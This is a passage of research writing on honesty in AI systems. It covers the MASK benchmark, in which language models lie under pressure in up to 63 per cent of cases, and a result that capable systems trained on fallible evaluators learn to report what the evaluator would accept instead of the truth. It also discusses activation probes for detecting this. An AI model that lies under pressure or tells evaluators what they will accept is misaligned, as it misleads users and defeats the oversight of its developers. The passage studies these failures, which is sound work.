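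This example resembles Putnam's concealment. S stands its ground whether its army is strong or weak, so Ward's definition, taken literally, gives S no belief about its own strength in this game. S still counts as a deceiver, because it only has to lack the belief that its army is strong. An observer could find out what S believes only in a situation where T was certain to hold back, so that S had no reason to pretend.

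*The MASK Benchmark* applies a similar idea to language models. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 prompts that pressure a model to state a falsehood, for instance in a press statement. They also asked the model neutral questions about the same fact, which gave it no reason to lie. They treated a model as having a belief only if it answered the neutral questions consistently, and as lying if its statement under pressure contradicted that belief.

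This separates honesty from accuracy. A model that wrongly believes the US poverty rate was below 5 per cent in 2020, and says so under pressure, is inaccurate but honest. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues listed individual lying rates for ten models, which ranged from 27 to 63 per cent of cases. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

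The MASK researchers checked their method by asking GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied. Its answer agreed with their verdict in 83.6 per cent of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This supports the method, but the check relies on another report from the same model. MASK infers a model's beliefs from its answers to neutral questions, so if the model consistently told the same lie in those answers, the benchmark would record the lie as its belief.

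Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, studied whether training could ensure that an AI system honestly reports its beliefs, even about things its developers cannot check. They represented the system's beliefs as a causal model of the world and defined an honest answer as the one most probable according to that model. A truthful answer is one that is correct. A football referee who trusts a mistaken linesman gives an honest answer that is not truthful.

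Their results rely on several assumptions:

- The developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, and each question asks for the value of one of them.
- The system is never mistaken about what it directly observes.
- The system is *robustly capable*, which means that it finds the best policy for its goal however conditions change.
- The developers reward answers only on the basis of what they can observe.

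Under these and some more technical conditions, a sufficiently capable system that has enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful. The developers might therefore hope to make it honest by rewarding true answers, but they can only reward answers that an evaluator judges to be true. Suppose they train a system to say whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer evaluates its answers. One system might learn to report whether the code is correct, and another might learn to report what the engineer would conclude. Both systems give the same answers and receive the same reward unless the code contains a fault too subtle for the engineer to find.

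Friedl and colleagues proved that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will report what the evaluator would conclude. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a system may learn to do this if the evaluator would make mistakes in some other conditions. This second result assumes that the training method doesn't favour some robustly capable systems over others, and it shows only that such a method may produce a dishonest system, not that it probably will. A method that favoured honest systems for some reason other than the reward could avoid this problem.

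The two code-checking systems would behave differently on code with a subtle fault, so they do not settle whether identical behaviour in every situation guarantees identical beliefs. Someone who defines belief by dispositions can therefore say how the systems differ. But the engineer cannot use this difference to tell them apart, because she does not know the right answer in the cases where they disagree. The systems also need not differ in belief, since both may believe that the code is faulty and one may simply want to say what the engineer will accept.

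Internal evidence could help here, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might use it to give feedback during training. If an engineer has a reliable probe for what a system believes about code, she can use it on code she cannot judge herself. But she has to train or check the probe on code she *can* judge, where "this code is correct" and "an engineer would call this code correct" are either both true or both false. The probe may have learned to detect either one, just as the system may have learned to report either one. Herrmann and Levinstein gave a similar warning about statements that are both true and easy to verify.

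Suppose she finds two patterns in the activations, one for each of these statements, and does not know which is which. She could give the system a task that fails if the code has a fault, let it rewrite the code before using it, and then change each pattern in turn. If changing one of them makes the system rewrite correct code, that pattern probably represents whether the code is correct. This conclusion depends on her assumption that the system wants the task to succeed.
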